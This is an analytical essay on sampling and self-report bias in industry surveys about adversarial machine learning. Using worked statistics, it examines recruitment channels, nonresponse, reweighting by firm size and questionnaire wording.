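For their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues began by recruiting people the first two authors knew. One researches ML security at EPFL, a Swiss university, and the other works at QuantPi, a German company. Their acquaintances have probably heard more about AML than most practitioners have. The same is probably true of Bieringer and colleagues' contacts.

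The team next recruited in Slack communities, some of which, such as DataTalks.Club and a group for users of the R programming language, have no particular connection to security. Another was the community around the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library for attacking and defending ML models. Hardly anyone would join that community without knowing what AML is.

The paper does not report how many respondents came from each community, and a few people can make a noticeable difference. Overall, 40 of 139 respondents (the paper's 28.7 percent) reported AML knowledge. If 20 respondents had come from the Toolbox community and 18 of them knew about AML, the share among everyone else would be 22 of 119, or 18 percent. The researchers used different links to track their recruiting strategies, so they could probably have published the result for each strategy with very little extra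 work.

The survey probably missed people who don't take part in professional online communities, or for whom ML is a small part of the job. It therefore probably overestimates the share of practitioners who know about AML. It probably also overestimates concern about the attacks and the use of protective measures, such as documentation and incident response plans, because respondents who knew about AML reported more of both. Those respondents did not differ significantly from the others in whether anyone had got around their AI systems, so the figure of 17.3 percent for such incidents may be less affected.

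In 2023 Grosse and colleagues recruited participants for their second survey in Slack communities for MLOps (running ML models in production), for MLSecOps (doing so securely) and for women who program in Python. They argue that the questionnaire required no knowledge of security, so it could draw on a broader population than earlier studies. That is an advantage, but they also write that many participants were "eager to contribute due to their interest in the topic", so the sample was partly self-selected.

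Whether a surplus of security-minded respondents matters depends on the question. Most of the second survey is about who can access a system's data, model and outputs, and the researchers found no significant correlation between these answers and respondents' knowledge of AI security. If there really is none, the surplus does not bias the results on access. However, because the researchers ran 56 tests, they used a strict significance threshold of 0.0009. With roughly 200 respondents, only correlations stronger than about 0.23 would pass, so the researchers could have missed weaker ones.

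In one correlation that did pass, respondents with more general AI knowledge took less of their training data from public sources (a correlation of −0.23). If the survey attracted unusually knowledgeable people, it probably understates how much public data industry uses, and therefore how many opportunities attackers have to poison that data.

Grosse and colleagues did not pay respondents in either survey, so that nobody would take part for the money. But without payment, interest in the topic becomes one of the main reasons to take part, which is arguably a worse problem for a survey about awareness than people taking part for money.

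### A paid job on Upwork

Mink and colleagues paid participants about $59 an hour and did not mention security in their advertisement, so data scientists had the same reason to apply whether or not security interested them. None of the other ML studies addresses self-selection as directly.

However, the advertisement could only reach people on Upwork. (One interviewee was an acquaintance on whom the researchers had tried out the interview.) The interviewees were between 23 and 37 years old, and 17 of the 21 were men, which the researchers attribute to the makeup of freelancing platforms. The sample also had fewer people with PhDs and many more with bachelor's degrees than Bieringer and colleagues' sample. This probably lowered awareness of AML, because the few interviewees who had learned about it at university were all in master's programs at the time, and research papers were one of the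 main ways to learn about it.

The sample probably lacks senior staff at large technology companies, employees whose contracts forbid side jobs, and specialists in ML security, who are unlikely to look for work at $59 an hour. The finding that nearly half of the interviewees did not know about adversarial machine learning may therefore overstate ignorance in industry as a whole, though it could be about right for rank-and-file data scientists.

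### The same questions on six platforms

Guesses like these would be easier to check if someone had given the same ML security questionnaire to people recruited through several channels. The closest study is from ordinary software development. In *Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies*, Kaur, Amft and colleagues (2022) gave the same questionnaire to 706 people with software development experience. They recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk, a marketplace for small online tasks), Prolific (a platform for research participants), the freelancing sites Upwork and Freelancer, the public contact addresses of Google Play developers, and computer science courses in the United States and Germany.

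| | MTurk | Prolific | Upwork | Freelancer | Google Play | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 101 | 122 | 72 | 100 | 103 | 208 |
| No security training | 3% | 31% | 21% | 15% | 25% | 18% |
| Security training while working | 55% | 23% | 42% | 48% | 53% | 38% |
| Attended a security event | 46% | 25% | 38% | 37% | 20% | 42% |
| Disclosed a software vulnerability | 29% | 29% | 46% | 40% | 22% | 26% |
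| Built authorization or authentication | 43% | 59% | 82% | 86% | 84% | 69% |

A researcher who recruited on MTurk would report that almost every developer has had some security training, while one who recruited on Prolific would report that nearly a third have had none. Both are ordinary ways to recruit, yet differences of this size can easily exceed the changes over time that people try to infer from successive surveys.

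The platforms also can't be ranked from least to most security-minded. Google Play developers were the least likely to have attended a security event, but more than four fifths had built features that control who may log in and what they may do. Upwork had the highest share of people who had disclosed a vulnerability, which is a reason to doubt the guess that Mink and colleagues' sample leans toward ignorance. A selection ratio depends on both the channel and the trait, so it makes little sense to call a channel biased or unbiased in general.

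Some of the differences may come from how people answer. The MTurk figures are high on several questions. Kaur and colleagues found so many invalid and near-identical answers in their first MTurk run that they repeated it with two programming questions as a test. They also note that students often mistook security classes for security events.

The comparison leaves out the channels that matter most here. The 59 earlier security studies that Kaur and colleagues reviewed used personal or professional networks 29 times, security events 13 times and Upwork once. Kaur and colleagues deliberately did not test networks, social media or events because the outcome would depend on who the researchers know and where they are. That makes sense for their purpose, but the same dependence is a problem for surveys that rely on these channels, because another team might reach quite different people and get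 a different answer.

### Awareness rates from different questions

The studies' awareness figures are hard to compare because they come from different samples and measure different things. Five of the 28 organizations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed (18 percent) claimed a working knowledge of AML. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 28.7 percent of respondents reported AML knowledge. A little over half of the people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed knew about it, and seven of the 12 respondents in the survey by Kakkad and colleagues (58 percent) said they keep up with security threats to ML. Awareness appears to triple in a few years when the figures are ordered by publication date, but the increase may reflect these differences between the studies.

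However, the studies asked quite different questions. A working knowledge is more than having heard of something, and Siva Kumar and colleagues were counting organizations. Grosse and colleagues report asking whether respondents had taken a lecture in ML, security or AML, so the 28.7 percent may partly reflect education. Mink and colleagues asked whether interviewees knew of AML and then had them explain it. Keeping up with threats is a habit that could consist of reading headlines on LinkedIn. Boenisch and colleagues measured awareness with a score that, according to Grosse and colleagues, also covers ordinary cybersecurity.

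Unexpectedly, Upwork freelancers who had seen no mention of security in the advertisement were more "aware" than a sample drawn partly from a community for AML software. Either the guesses about the recruitment channels are wrong or, more likely, the wording of the questions affects the answers more than the channel does. Showing a real trend would require asking the same question of people recruited through the same channel in two different years.

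### People who declined and people who did not qualify

Researchers rarely learn why people don't take part, but Grosse and colleagues recorded some of the reasons in 2022. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they lacked the knowledge, had not encountered the topic or did not find it relevant to their area. One more person declined over confidentiality, and five others submitted empty forms.

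The nine refusals are the most direct evidence of self-selection in this literature, because these people left for reasons closely tied to what the survey measured. Counting them would hardly change the result. If none of the nine knew about AML, the share who do would drop from 29 percent (40 of 139) to 27 percent (40 of 148). But many others may have read the message and left for the same reasons without explaining why.

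The paper does not state how many people the team contacted. If it was 500, then 361 people did not respond, and the share with AML knowledge among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 8 percent (if none of the 361 had it) to 80 percent (if they all did). Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires assumptions about the people who did not respond. Response rates can be far lower with mass emails. Kaur and colleagues wrote to 76,978 Google Play developers and got 103 valid responses, about one in 750, although many of the addresses were inactive or led to ticket systems.

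Refusals can also exclude people who know a good deal about AML. This may be true of the person who cited confidentiality and of the two multinationals that turned down Bieringer and colleagues, since companies that have been attacked or have elaborate defenses have more to hide.

About a quarter of the people who started the survey that Grosse and colleagues published in 2024 skipped parts of it. Asked whether third parties could access their training data, 71.6 percent said no and 6.6 percent said the data was public. The other 21.8 percent gave another answer or none. If all of them had made their data public, the share with public data would be 28 percent instead of 7. Grosse and colleagues report missing answers for each question, which lets readers work this out.

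Surveys can also include respondents from outside the target population. The 2022 survey describes its 139 participants as industrial practitioners, but 35 of them were academics without industry experience. The team had planned to compare academia with industry, then learned that the questionnaire was too specific to industry for academics to answer. By then, the team could not tell from the answers which participants were academics.

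The 35 academics in the sample matter because they might well know more about AML than the other 104 respondents. If 18 of the academics knew about AML, 22 of the others did, or 21 percent. That share would be 5 percent if all the academics knew about AML and 38 percent if none did. Grosse and colleagues note that including academics may have led them to underestimate how often attacks occur. If all 24 people who reported that somebody had got around an AI system were from industry, the rate in industry would be 23 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for the whole sample.

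The two people whom Mink and colleagues removed for lack of experience had both passed a screening survey. The researchers could also look at profiles and CVs; in an anonymous questionnaire, both people would probably have been counted. The problem can be much bigger on paid platforms. Kaur and colleagues excluded 68 people whose answers in the main survey contradicted their earlier claim to have worked as developers. They cite a study by Danilova and colleagues in which 42 percent of the users who advertised programming skills on another platform, Clickworker, did not meet the researchers' criteria. Payment usefully brings in people who are not interested in the topic, but some of them will exaggerate their qualifications.

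### How far selection could move a result

Readers can't look up the selection ratio for any of these studies, but they can calculate what different ratios would imply. Let π be the share of the target population with a trait, such as knowledge of AML, and let r be the selection ratio. If people without the trait have a chance q of ending up in the sample, people with it have a chance rq. The expected share in the sample is then

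s = πrq / (πrq + (1 − π)q).

The q cancels out, so it doesn't matter how few people responded overall. Solving for π gives

π = s / (s + r(1 − s)).

In 2022, 28.7 percent of respondents reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning (AML). If people with AML knowledge were three times as likely to take part as others, the true share would be 0.287/(0.287 + 3 × 0.713), or 12 percent. If they were only half as likely, perhaps because their employers told them not to discuss AML, the true share would be 45 percent. Chance error in a random sample of 139 would only produce a range of about 22 to 37 percent.

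The table applies the formula to three results. In each row, r is the selection ratio for the trait in the first column. The second row assumes that 11 of the 21 interviewees knew about AML.

| Result | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports AML knowledge (Grosse and colleagues, 2022) | 45% | 29% | 17% | 12% | 7% |
| Knows about AML (Mink and colleagues) | 69% | 52% | 35% | 27% | 18% |
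| Does not secure its ML systems (Siva Kumar and colleagues) | 94% | 88% | 79% | 71% | 59% |

The third result is the most robust. For the true share to be only 50 percent, organizations that don't secure their ML systems would have to be more than seven times as likely to be in Microsoft's sample as those that do. Organizations that need help may be more willing to talk to Microsoft, so a ratio above 1 is possible, but seven seems high. Considering selection alone, it is reasonable to conclude that most organizations don't secure their ML systems, but not that the share is 88 percent.

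For AML knowledge, the likely direction of the bias is more useful than any single corrected figure. If people who know about AML were at least as likely to respond to the 2022 survey as people who don't, then 28.7 percent is roughly an upper limit on the share of practitioners who know about it, apart from chance error and wrong answers. The sample probably overrepresents informed people, yet fewer than a third of respondents were informed, which is decent evidence that most practitioners are not. The same bias weakens claims that practitioners are worried or well defended, because informed respondents raise those figures too.

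### More volunteers

Grosse and colleagues write that their sample of 271 has a margin of error of about 6 percent, and that reducing it to 2 percent would take several thousand participants. These figures are right for a random sample, but recruiting several thousand more volunteers would not remove selection bias.

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that shows why. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) gives it in this form:

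sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

N is the population size and n is the sample size. The standard deviation σ measures how much people differ on the trait, and it is 0.5 for a yes-or-no trait that half the population has. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the population between having the trait and being in the sample. In a random sample, ρ is zero on average.

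Suppose that 271 of one million ML practitioners respond, that half of the million have some trait, and that ρ is 0.005. The square root is about 60.7, so the error is 0.005 × 60.7 × 0.5 = 0.15. The survey estimate would be 65 percent instead of 50.

A random sample of size m from a large population has a typical squared error of σ²/m. Setting this equal to the squared error in Meng's identity shows how many random draws would do as well as the volunteers:

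m = n / ((N − n)ρ²).

For these numbers, m is about 11. The 271 volunteers contain as much information about the population's average as 11 people drawn at random.

A correlation of only 0.005 is enough to move the estimate from 50 to 65 percent. The correlation has to be small because almost nobody in the population is in the sample. The same shift corresponds to a selection ratio of about 1.9, meaning that people with the trait were about 1.9 times as likely to respond, which is an ordinary amount of extra interest. If this ratio stayed the same, a survey of 2,710 volunteers would still report about 65 percent, but with a margin of error of 2 points instead of 6. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a paper on the limits of passively collected data, also concludes from Meng's work that more data is a very inefficient remedy for poor sampling.

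Researchers can't estimate ρ from the sample alone, because they would also need to know about the people outside it. *Big data, big problems* (2021) discusses how statisticians calculated ρ for surveys of COVID-19 vaccination by comparing the surveys' estimates with official records of how many Americans had received a vaccine. There is no such record of who knows about AML.

### Samples that match on age, gender and degree

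A common defence of these recruitment methods is that the sample still resembles the population. Grosse and colleagues, for example, find that their 271 respondents closely match AI practitioners in general on gender, age and academic degree, and conclude that their sample "matches the underlying population".

Their benchmark for that population is the annual survey by Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Kaggle's respondents are also volunteers, so the match shows that two groups of volunteers have similar demographics. The match is also imperfect, because the study's respondents had experience with AI closer to that of Kaggle's American participants than to that of its participants worldwide, and the distribution of team sizes differed. The researchers had also monitored the share of women while recruiting, so the match on gender is partly a result of how they recruited.

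A sample that exactly matches the population on gender can still overstate how many practitioners know about AML. Suppose that 80 percent of practitioners are men, that 10 percent of both men and women know about AML, and that those who know are three times as likely to respond. If researchers recruit until 80 percent of their sample are men, 25 percent of both the men and the women in the sample will know about AML, which is two and a half times the true rate.

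Matching helps only if respondents resemble non-respondents of the same age, gender and degree on whatever the survey measures. The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. Gender made little consistent difference to how respondents rated the attacks, and the researchers found no effect of general education. Knowledge of AML did make a difference to both concern and the number of protective measures. The sample therefore matches on traits that hardly affect these answers, and nobody can check whether it matches on knowledge of AML.

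Political polls offer a harder test because the election result is known afterwards. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines a large 2024 US presidential election poll whose respondents were chosen to resemble the population. In states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, the errors were within the range that chance would explain. In states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, the error in Donald Trump's share was more than ten times the standard error of a random sample of that size. Matching had not removed the difference between people who answered and people who didn't, and the larger samples made that difference easier to detect.

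The match in the 2024 AI survey is still useful because it rules out a few crude distortions, such as a sample made up almost entirely of students. Grosse and colleagues also point out that they were looking for conceptual mismatches between academic research and practice, which doesn't require precise percentages. For example, they estimate that at most about 11 percent of respondents work with as much alterable training data as most poisoning papers assume. With a selection ratio of 3 for such respondents, the true share would be 4 percent, and with a ratio of one third it would be 26 percent. The assumption would describe a minority in either case, but a company might make quite different decisions about its defenses at 4 percent than at 26 percent.

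## Which organizations are in the samples

Claims about industry are usually about organizations, but age, gender and academic degree describe only the people in a sample. For the most part, large technology firms do not dominate the practitioner studies, despite a common complaint that they dominate research on industry practice. Microsoft's study is a partial exception.

| Study | Sample | Size of organization | Largest sectors | Region |
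|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | 28 organizations | 18 over 1,000 employees, 10 small or medium | Cybersecurity 10, healthcare 5, government 4 | Mostly US and Europe |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 people | 9 people in companies under 50, 6 in larger ones under 200 | Cybersecurity, healthcare and business intelligence, 3 people each | Europe |
| Grosse and colleagues (2022) | 139 people | 22% under 50, 32% over 500 | Healthcare 13%, IT security 11% | 69% US and Europe |
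| Grosse and colleagues (2024) | 271 people | 34% under 50, 28% over 1,000 | Healthcare 16%, cybersecurity 14%, automotive 9% | 77% North America and Europe |

### Large firms, technology firms and firms that publish

Only Microsoft's sample consists mostly of large organizations, and it includes no start-ups. But a hospital group or a ministry can employ thousands of people without being a technology firm. Siva Kumar and colleagues list size and field separately, so readers can't tell how many of the 18 large organizations were in technology. If cybersecurity, social media analytics and translation count as technology, 12 organizations qualify. At least two of them must be large, because the sample has only ten smaller organizations, and all 12 could be. (The fields add up to 29 for 28 organizations, so there is a counting mistake somewhere.)

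In the 2024 survey by Grosse and colleagues, more respondents worked in companies with fewer than 50 employees than in companies with more than 1,000. Bieringer and colleagues turned to small companies because they could present the project directly to decision-makers there. Mink and colleagues describe their 21 interviewees by what they worked on, such as a postal service's finances or faulty car parts. Seven worked with clients' data, so their employers may not have run the models themselves. Kakkad and colleagues describe their respondents by education and experience rather than by employer.

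Large technology firms are more prominent as authors and as examples. The Microsoft team measured ML security against the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of routines for building secure software. Microsoft developed it after the CodeRed worm exploited a one-line error in its web server in 2001. The team calls something a "gap" if these routines provide it for ordinary software but ML lacks it, such as a shared database of known vulnerabilities. That standard is sensible for a company with a formal development process, but a start-up with eight employees might have different problems.

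Microsoft's size also helped it get access to companies. It got interviews at 18 large organizations, while two multinationals turned Bieringer and colleagues down. Bieringer and colleagues note that corporate research groups conduct many of the studies of industrial practitioners, which they attribute to companies' reluctance to talk to outsiders. An academic team might not have been able to recruit a sample comparable to Microsoft's.

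The best-known attacks also involve large or prominent companies. Mink and colleagues give examples of real attacks on the malware scanner VirusTotal, facial recognition at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that Tay is one reason poisoning got the most votes in their study. A medium-sized financial technology company told them it was worried about inappropriate recommendations "like attack on Tay". So an incident at a large technology firm can shape the answers in a sample that includes no such firm.

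### Sector and region

Ten of the 28 organizations in Microsoft's study (36 percent) were in cybersecurity, compared with 11 and 14 percent of respondents in the two surveys by Grosse and colleagues. This could affect the results, because people in security companies seem to see ML attacks differently. In the 2022 survey, the 15 respondents from IT security rated backdoors, evasion and membership inference as more relevant to their work than the other 124 respondents did. The difference was largest for backdoors, which the security group rated 3.0 on average and the others rated 1.6.

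The researchers made seven comparisons of this kind, including one for healthcare, and only the difference for backdoors remains significant after a Bonferroni correction. The averages also seem to include replies without a rating, so part of the difference may come from respondents at security companies skipping fewer questions. If the difference is taken at face value, raising the share of security companies from 11 to 36 percent would raise the average rating for backdoors from about 1.75 to 2.1. The 18 respondents from healthcare were not significantly more worried about membership inference than the rest, although their training data may contain patient records. The researchers say this test may have had too few participants.

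Missing sectors can matter as much as overrepresented ones, since a ranking of attacks from a sample without carmakers is of little use to a carmaker. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed no one from organizations that make products like cars or drones, and they suggest this may be why attacks in the physical world, such as a doctored road sign, got no votes. In the 2022 survey, by contrast, two of the three reported evasion cases concerned autonomous vehicles.

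All the samples in the table tilt toward North America and Europe. In the 2024 survey, 2.5 percent of respondents, about seven people, worked for companies headquartered in East Asia, and only one worked for a Latin American company. Seven people are enough to show that something happens in East Asia, but too few to estimate how common it is in China, Japan or South Korea. Language is one cause of the tilt, since the 2022 survey was limited to English speakers and Mink and colleagues required English for their interviews.

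Respondents' answers could depend on the laws in their region. Some respondents in the 2022 survey considered membership inference relevant because leaking personal data would violate regulations, and one named the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. Companies under other laws may be less concerned about the same attack, or concerned for other reasons. None of the samples has enough respondents outside North America and Europe to test this.

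### People, firms and systems

Counting people instead of companies can also change whether large firms dominate a sample. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a study of how companies adopt tools based on language models, interviewed 16 people from 12 companies. Seven of the companies (58 percent) had more than 1,000 employees. People from those seven could make up anywhere from 44 percent of the interviewees, if each large company supplied only one, to 69 percent, if the four interviewees beyond the first from each company all came from large ones.

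The share of practitioners who work at a given type of company differs more from that type's share of all companies when companies vary widely in how many ML practitioners they employ. If the 2024 survey by Grosse and colleagues were a random sample of practitioners, large companies would be more likely to appear in it because they employ more practitioners. Converting shares of practitioners into shares of companies requires dividing each type's share by its average number of practitioners per company, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent.

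The second row of the next table assumes 2 practitioners in a small firm, 10 in a medium-sized one and 100 in a large one. The third row counts each respondent's system once for every user, assuming 1,000 users for a small firm's system, 10,000 for a medium-sized firm's and one million for a large firm's. These assumed numbers are invented, and the middle column treats everyone between the two reported groups as medium-sized.

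| Unit | Under 50 employees | 50 to 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| Firms | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Systems, weighted by users | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

The same 271 people could therefore represent a population of small firms or one in which nearly everybody uses a large firm's model. Anyone planning courses would want to know about practitioners, while a government agency advising companies would want to know about firms. The last row is the closest measure of the risk to the public, and by that measure the surveys have too few respondents from large firms.

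Even the number of users is an incomplete measure, because companies build on one another's models. In the 2024 survey, 48 percent of respondents said they fine-tune a third party's model, training it further on their own data. In Microsoft's study, ten of the 28 organizations used ML as a service from a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and one interviewee said they expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. A weakness at the provider could affect all its customers, but a count of firms would record it only once.

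### Reweighting six organizations

Reweighting corrects a sample's mix by giving each group the weight it has in the target population. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that only six of the 28 organizations were ready to assign staff to the problem of AML, and that all six were large or governmental. The raw rate is 21 percent. If the weight of large organizations is w, and the shares ready to assign staff are p_L among large organizations and p_S among small ones, the reweighted rate is

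w × p_L + (1 − w) × p_S.

If all six were among the 18 large organizations, p_L is 6/18 and p_S is 0/10. The rate then falls to 0.3 percent if large firms are 1 percent of firms. If large firms get half the weight, perhaps because the claim is about employees rather than firms, the rate is 17 percent.

However, "large or governmental" does not rule out that one of the six was a small government body. The last column shows the result if one was.

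| Weight of large organizations | All six are large | Five large, one small |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 10% | 3% | 12% |
| 50% | 17% | 19% |
| 64% (as in the sample) | 21% | 21% |

Moving a single organization from one group to the other changes the rate per firm from 0.3 to 10 percent, because the ten small organizations now carry 99 percent of the weight and the 18 large ones only 1 percent. The reweighted sample is about as informative as a sample of ten. Even if those ten were a random draw and none was ready to assign staff, the true share among small organizations could be as high as 26 percent (the one-sided 95 percent bound). The 0.3 percent figure is less precise than it looks, since it mostly reflects the assumption that no small organization is ready to assign staff if none of the ten was.

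The weights of 1 and 50 percent are also assumptions. A business register could provide the share of large firms among all firms, but weighting a claim about organizations that use ML requires their share among ML users, which also depends on how AI use varies with firm size. If large firms are 1 percent of all firms and are five times as likely to use ML, they make up 0.05/(0.05 + 0.99), or 4.8 percent, of the firms that use it. The reweighted rate would then be 1.6 percent instead of 0.3 percent. The data on firm size and AI use both have to come from the same country and roughly the same year as the claim, since AI-use figures from before small firms adopted it would give large firms too much weight.

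Microsoft's main result holds up much better when the sample is reweighted by organization size. Of the 25 organizations that gave a usable answer, three secured their ML systems. The paper doesn't break this down by size. In the worst case, all three were small, and so were the three government organizations without a usable answer. Four of the remaining seven small organizations, or 57 percent, would then not secure their systems, and neither would any of the large ones. Apart from chance error and selection, no choice of weights can therefore bring the unsecured share below 57 percent, so it remains a majority whether one counts firms or employees.

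### Firm size and reported attacks

Reweighting by size matters only if large and small organizations differ. The difference between six of 18 and none of ten is not significant at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.06). Grosse and colleagues tested firm size directly in their larger 2022 survey. They expected exposure to attacks to increase with organization size and with AI maturity, which ranged from evaluating possible uses of ML to having had models in production for years. They found no statistically significant relation for either, and in their introduction they write that exposure "is not related to organization size".

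That wording is stronger than the evidence. Only 24 of the 139 respondents reported that somebody had got around an AI system, and most of those cases were not clearly AML attacks. Of the 139 respondents, 45 came from organizations with more than 500 employees. A test comparing them with the other 94 at the usual 5 percent level would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the true rates were about 31 percent in the large organizations and 11 percent in the rest. If the large organizations had twice the rate of the others (26 against 13 percent), the test would miss the difference about half the time.

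Grosse and colleagues used a more efficient method than this two-way split. Their ordinal regression uses six size bands and seven stages of AI maturity to predict the number of incidents, from none to more than four. Each step up in size raises a respondent's predicted score by 0.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.13. The printed cutoffs are consistent with a probit model, which uses a normal curve to convert the score into a probability, so one can convert the interval into rates. The next table does this, with the sample's overall rate of 17.3 percent at the middle of each scale.

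| | Lower end of the interval | Best estimate | Upper end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest firms | 25% | 17% | 10% |
| Largest firms | 11% | 18% | 27% |
| Least mature AI use | 21% | 11% | 5% |
| Most mature AI use | 14% | 26% | 41% |

The best estimate for firm size is close to no difference, but the data are also compatible with large firms having well over twice the rate of small ones, or less than half. "No significant relation" is particularly misleading for AI maturity, where the best estimate is that the rate more than doubles between the least and the most mature users (p = 0.19). That result is too weak to show that mature users report more incidents, but it is not evidence that maturity makes no difference.

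The test is even weaker for strictly defined AML attacks, because the survey had only five cases. If organization size made no difference, there would be about a 4 percent chance that at least four of the five came from the 45 respondents in large organizations, so a less lopsided split would not stand out from chance. The size bands also hide differences between organizations. The top band starts at 500 employees, so it would group a regional insurer with the world's largest software company.

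Grosse and colleagues also tested whether firm size and AI maturity predicted how many kinds of protective measure an organization had. The result for firm size is more informative in this test because every respondent contributes a number between zero and seven, whereas in the earlier test 24 people contributed nearly all the information. The interval for the difference between the smallest and largest firms extends less than half a standard deviation in either direction. AI maturity did predict the number of measures (p = 0.004). If these results hold outside the sample, including too many large firms in a survey would not distort the number of measures much, but including too many mature users of AI would inflate it. Microsoft's study may well have that problem, because it was limited to organizations with fairly mature ML investments.

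### Developers of frontier models

No sample includes an identifiable developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Only two of the organizations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed built their ML systems from scratch, and the study dates from 2020. The start-ups in the study by Bieringer and colleagues worked on narrower applications, and none of the projects that Mink and colleagues list involved training a general-purpose model. The two surveys by Grosse and colleagues were anonymous. About 77 respondents in the 2024 survey worked for companies with more than 1,000 employees, but the published results don't show whether any of those companies was a frontier developer.

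Newer studies of language models don't necessarily fill this gap. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 people, at organizations from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, about how they evaluate products built on language models. The researchers deliberately chose people who write prompts for existing models and integrate those models into products, rather than people who do fundamental research on models or change their architecture. Some of the 19 may work for large technology firms, but the interviews are not about building frontier models.

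A larger random survey would be an inefficient way to reach frontier developers. If one in 1,000 ML practitioners worked for one, a random sample of 271 practitioners would miss all of them 76 percent of the time, and a random sample of firms would be even more likely to miss them because there are so few. Researchers could instead approach every frontier developer by name, which would eliminate sampling error if they all agreed. But with so few companies, each refusal would leave a large gap in the data, and anonymity would be hard to promise.

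## Self-reported practice

Survey results depend on what one employee at each company knows and chooses to tell researchers, even if every frontier developer takes part. A defense or an attack appears in the results only if the respondent knows about it, remembers it, is willing and allowed to mention it, and understands the question as the researchers meant it. A larger or more random sample does not correct errors at any of these points.

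### What a respondent can know

Several of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed worked apart from anyone who might run a defense. Some data scientists didn't know how their colleagues gathered or processed the data, and one data engineer knew little about the models others built with it. An interviewee in banking described the information security team as "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with it. At some companies, though, a security team did inspect the ML systems or try to break into the infrastructure.

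An interviewee who says "We have no defense" may only mean "I know of none". The finding that 20 of the 21 interviewees had not implemented a defense themselves is fairly reliable, because people usually know what they have built. The conclusion that their employers had no defense is less reliable. If 20 percent of companies defended their models somewhere, and a data scientist at such a company had a 50 percent chance of knowing about it, only 10 percent of data scientists would report a defense, even if they all answered honestly.

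Managers also do not always know what their staff do. One interviewee had removed private information from a dataset without being asked, so a manager at that company might have told a researcher that nobody did this.

In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, respondents' positions may have affected what they reported. The researchers compared 48 respondents in "technical" roles with 91 in "non-technical" ones and found no significant difference (p = 0.15) in how many circumventions, cases in which somebody got around an AI system, they had experienced. The labels were probably swapped, because ML engineers, ML researchers and data scientists alone make up about 90 of the respondents. If so, the 48 people in less technical roles, such as auditors, consultants and CEOs, reported an average of 0.81 circumventions each, compared with 0.34 for technical staff. This difference may be due to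 chance, but it is also what one would expect if managers hear about incidents more reliably than engineers do.

A respondent's knowledge can also create a misleading correlation. In the same survey, people who reported AML knowledge listed an average of 3.45 kinds of protective measure, compared with 2.72 for the others. Grosse and colleagues conclude that knowledge leads to more measures, but people who know the subject may just be better informed about what their organization already does. The main text gives a p-value of 0.0024 for the difference, but the appendix gives 0.05, which agrees with the printed test statistic, so the difference is less certain than the main text suggests.

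### How respondents read the question

Interviewers can catch some misunderstandings, such as when a participant confuses adversarial machine learning with generative adversarial networks. Others are harder to spot. One interviewee in the study by Mink and colleagues worked for a company that let outsiders query its models. This person knew about evasion but believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems, but attackers can often find a harmful input just by querying the model. In a questionnaire, the same person might have rated evasion as irrelevant, and readers would have taken the rating as information about the system.

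Interviewees showed similar misconceptions even after the researchers had given them a definition of AML and several examples, and only a detailed discussion cleared these up. Respondents to the 2022 survey got two sentences about each attack and had nobody to ask for clarification. Five of the replies that dismissed evasion referred to training data, which plays no part in an evasion attack.

Grosse and colleagues opened that survey by asking respondents for the most pressing security challenges in their daily work and in their organizations' AI systems. In the replies, they tagged 21 challenges as directly related to AML, 35 as ordinary security and 52 as data-related. They write that they had explicitly asked about AML, and that respondents raised other problems because these were more pressing. However, the printed question doesn't mention AML or attacks on models, so a respondent who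 wrote "user access control" was answering the question as printed. One respondent did say that traditional attacks were still the most prevalent, but most of the replies don't show whether respondents had compared attacks on models with traditional ones.

True answers can also mislead. In the 2024 survey by Grosse and colleagues, about 42 percent of the respondents who gave third parties no access to their training data took at least 1 percent of it from public sources, and 10 percent took more than three quarters of it from there. An attacker who can change a public web page may be able to poison such data without access to the company's copy. The researchers noticed the problem because they asked about both access and origin. If they had asked only about access, these systems would have looked safe from poisoning.

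The questionnaire's instructions also allowed educated guesses on the questions about data sources and the number of queries. This probably kept people from giving up, but the comparison with academic poisoning papers therefore rests partly on guesses. Readers can still tell what these respondents were asked, which they cannot do for the misnumbered question 13 in the survey by Kakkad and colleagues.

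### The invented threat

The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues included a fake attack, in which training data deletes the model. Respondents gave it an average rating of 0.26, far below the 2.37 for poisoning and the 1.71 for membership inference and model stealing, the two lowest-rated real attacks. The paper doesn't give the number of respondents who reported high concern about the fake attack.

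The fake threat's low average is slightly less reassuring than it looks. Respondents could also answer that they didn't know or didn't understand the threat, and the averages seem to count those answers as negative numbers. If so, part of the gap between the fake threat and the real ones comes from people who were confused by the fake one rather than people who recognized it as harmless.

People with AML knowledge were no better at dismissing the threat. They averaged 0.52, compared with 0.15 for everyone else, a difference that chance could easily explain. The threat is also less absurd than the researchers intended. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run hidden commands when a program opens them, so a tampered data file could delete a model. A respondent who rated the threat as relevant may have been careless or may have had this possibility in mind.

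Question order is another problem. All respondents saw the threats in the same order, with poisoning first, and poisoning got the highest ratings. In the appendix, the researchers decline to treat this as a result because they assume respondents were getting tired, but in the main text they say they confirm Microsoft's finding that poisoning is the most feared attack. The ratings only weakly support that claim, since fatigue could have produced the same ranking.

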